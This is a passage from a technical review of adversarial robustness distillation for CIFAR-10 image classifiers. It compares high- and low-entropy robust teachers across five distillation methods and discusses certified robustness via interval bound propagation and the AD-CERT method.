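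Experiments on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD fill part of this gap. Lee and Chung built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As this share grew, robust test accuracy fell both for a ResNet-18 with adversarial training and for one that learned from the Gowal teacher. With the Chen and Lee teacher, it stayed stable even at 20%. Robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the student had not fitted the unlearnable images. Because this experiment varies the share of unlearnable images directly, it supports the theory better than a correlation across teachers does.

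### The test across five methods

Lee and Chung propose choosing teachers by their entropy on unlearnable images. They approximate this set with the images that one adversarially trained network misclassifies at its peak, which avoids training 60 networks. They attack these images with ten-step PGD and average the entropy of the candidate teacher's predictions. Across many public robust networks, the student's final robust accuracy correlated strongly and positively with this entropy, but negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy.

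They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, including IGDM, which transfers information about the teacher's gradients. The low-entropy teacher, a larger Gowal network, had a mean entropy of 0.059, close to that of Zhao and colleagues' clean-trained teacher. The high-entropy teacher, a WRN-34-20 from Chen and Lee, had a mean entropy of 1.882, equivalent to probability spread evenly over 6.6 of the ten classes. The table shows the students' clean accuracy and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training.

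| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.26%, 40.07% | 85.26%, 49.62% |
| IAD | 84.41%, 40.49% | 84.83%, 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 84.37%, 38.40% | 84.44%, 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 84.10%, 40.51% | 85.69%, 52.08% |
| IGDM | 84.50%, 43.91% | 85.26%, 52.73% |
| Average | 84.33%, 40.68% | 85.10%, 50.59% |

Clean accuracy was nearly equal, but robust accuracy differed by ten points. If the survival share had stayed at 0.48, the extra 0.8 points of clean accuracy would have added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy, but the share rose to 0.59. The choice of teacher also mattered much more than the choice of method, since the high-entropy teacher's worst student was almost five points more robust than the other teacher's best.

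Robust overfitting accounts for about half of the gap. At the end of training, the two groups of students averaged 42.46% and 54.97% accuracy under 20-step PGD, a gap of 12.5 points. The first group had fallen 7.23 points from its peak and the second 0.53. If these declines were also measured under 20-step PGD, the gap between the peaks was only 5.8 points, so early stopping would have removed much of the first group's disadvantage, but not all of it.

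The two teachers in this comparison differ in architecture and training method as well as entropy. The high-entropy network was apparently trained with Chen and Lee's low-temperature distillation, so it had itself learned from soft labels. A teacher that is uncertain about difficult images is probably also less confident about other images. Softening one teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images would isolate the effect the theory describes.

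### Confidence gaps and accuracy gaps

The theory concerns the teacher's confidence and the student's capacity, not clean accuracy itself. It could still explain some failures that seem to come from a gap in clean accuracy, because more accurate teachers are often more confident. Zhao and colleagues' clean-trained teacher is an example. According to the theory, training on such confident labels should give the student little benefit over ordinary adversarial training. Softening the labels should help, as it did when Zhou and Pei raised the temperature of a clean-trained teacher.

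Comparing two robust teachers with similar clean accuracy separates the effect of confidence from that of accuracy fairly well. The Gowal WRN-28-10 has 87.50% clean accuracy, and Huang and colleagues report 86.03% for what appears to be the Chen and Lee WRN-34-20. A ResNet-18 student trained with RSLAD reached 40.57% robust accuracy with the Gowal teacher and 50.58% with the other. The 1.5-point difference in the teachers' clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the ten-point difference in their students' robust accuracy. The Bartoldson teacher has a much higher clean accuracy of 93.68%, but its student reached 44.42% robust accuracy, more than the Gowal teacher's student.

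The theory does not explain every failure. Nearly one-hot labels should leave a student about as robust as adversarial training does, but several of Zhou and Pei's small students with clean-trained teachers were clearly less robust. The clean-trained teacher's fragile features or a conflict between two teachers might also have contributed in these cases.

Zhou and Pei's own theory appears to support the opposite kind of label. In their account, a confident teacher helps the student through a stage in which a newly learned feature is still easy to attack. But Zhou and Pei assume that the student can eventually learn the feature, while Lee and Chung assume that it never can. A confident label could therefore help a large student and harm a small one on the same image, which fits the pattern that Zhou and Pei found with clean-trained teachers. To test this, one could make the teacher confident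 only on images that a WRN-34-10 can learn but a ResNet-18 cannot, then train both as students.

### Distillation for certified robustness

All these robustness results come from attacking the student. A verifier instead tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can make the student's answer wrong, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under AutoAttack.

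*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines a robust teacher with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns ranges with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ into ranges with centre $W\mu + b$ and half-width $|W|r$. These ranges contain every possible value but are often too wide. If two units both equal $x$, which can vary by $\epsilon$ in either direction, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but IBP gives a range from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$. Training with IBP encourages networks whose ranges stay narrow enough to prove robustness.

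Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(t(x) \,\|\, s(x')\big) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the cross-entropy for the worst logits that the ranges allow. They suggest that soft labels help because they set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes 70% and 10%, the student's logits should differ by $\ln 7$, or about 1.9. A one-hot label always rewards a larger difference.

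Teacher and student have the same architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 and those of CC-DIST, an earlier method that matches the teacher's internal activations.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student, CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| Student, AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |

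The order by certified accuracy is the exact reverse of the order by clean accuracy and by accuracy under attack. The teacher's certified accuracy reflects the verifier's failure to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and does not mean that the teacher is fragile. A teacher without provable robustness can still help train a student that has it.

The teacher's contribution is small, though. MTL-IBP, which combines IBP with adversarial training on the true labels, had 64.41% certified accuracy in a published benchmark, compared with 65.08% for AD-CERT in the main experiments. At 8/255, MTL-IBP had 35.41% and AD-CERT had 35.84%, while SortNet, a specialised architecture, reached 40.39%. The AD-CERT student at 8/255 also had only 53.69% clean accuracy, almost 20 points below its teacher.

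Melis and colleagues also tested distillation without IBP, including a student that learned only from a robust teacher's soft labels on clean images. They used temperature 1 and AutoAttack, so the doubts about Goldblum and colleagues' temperature and weaker attack don't apply. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the teacher had 78.95% clean and 42.48% robust accuracy, while this student had 81.32% clean and 0.52% robust accuracy. A student that matched the same kind of labels on adversarial examples had 77.08% clean and 41.64% robust accuracy.
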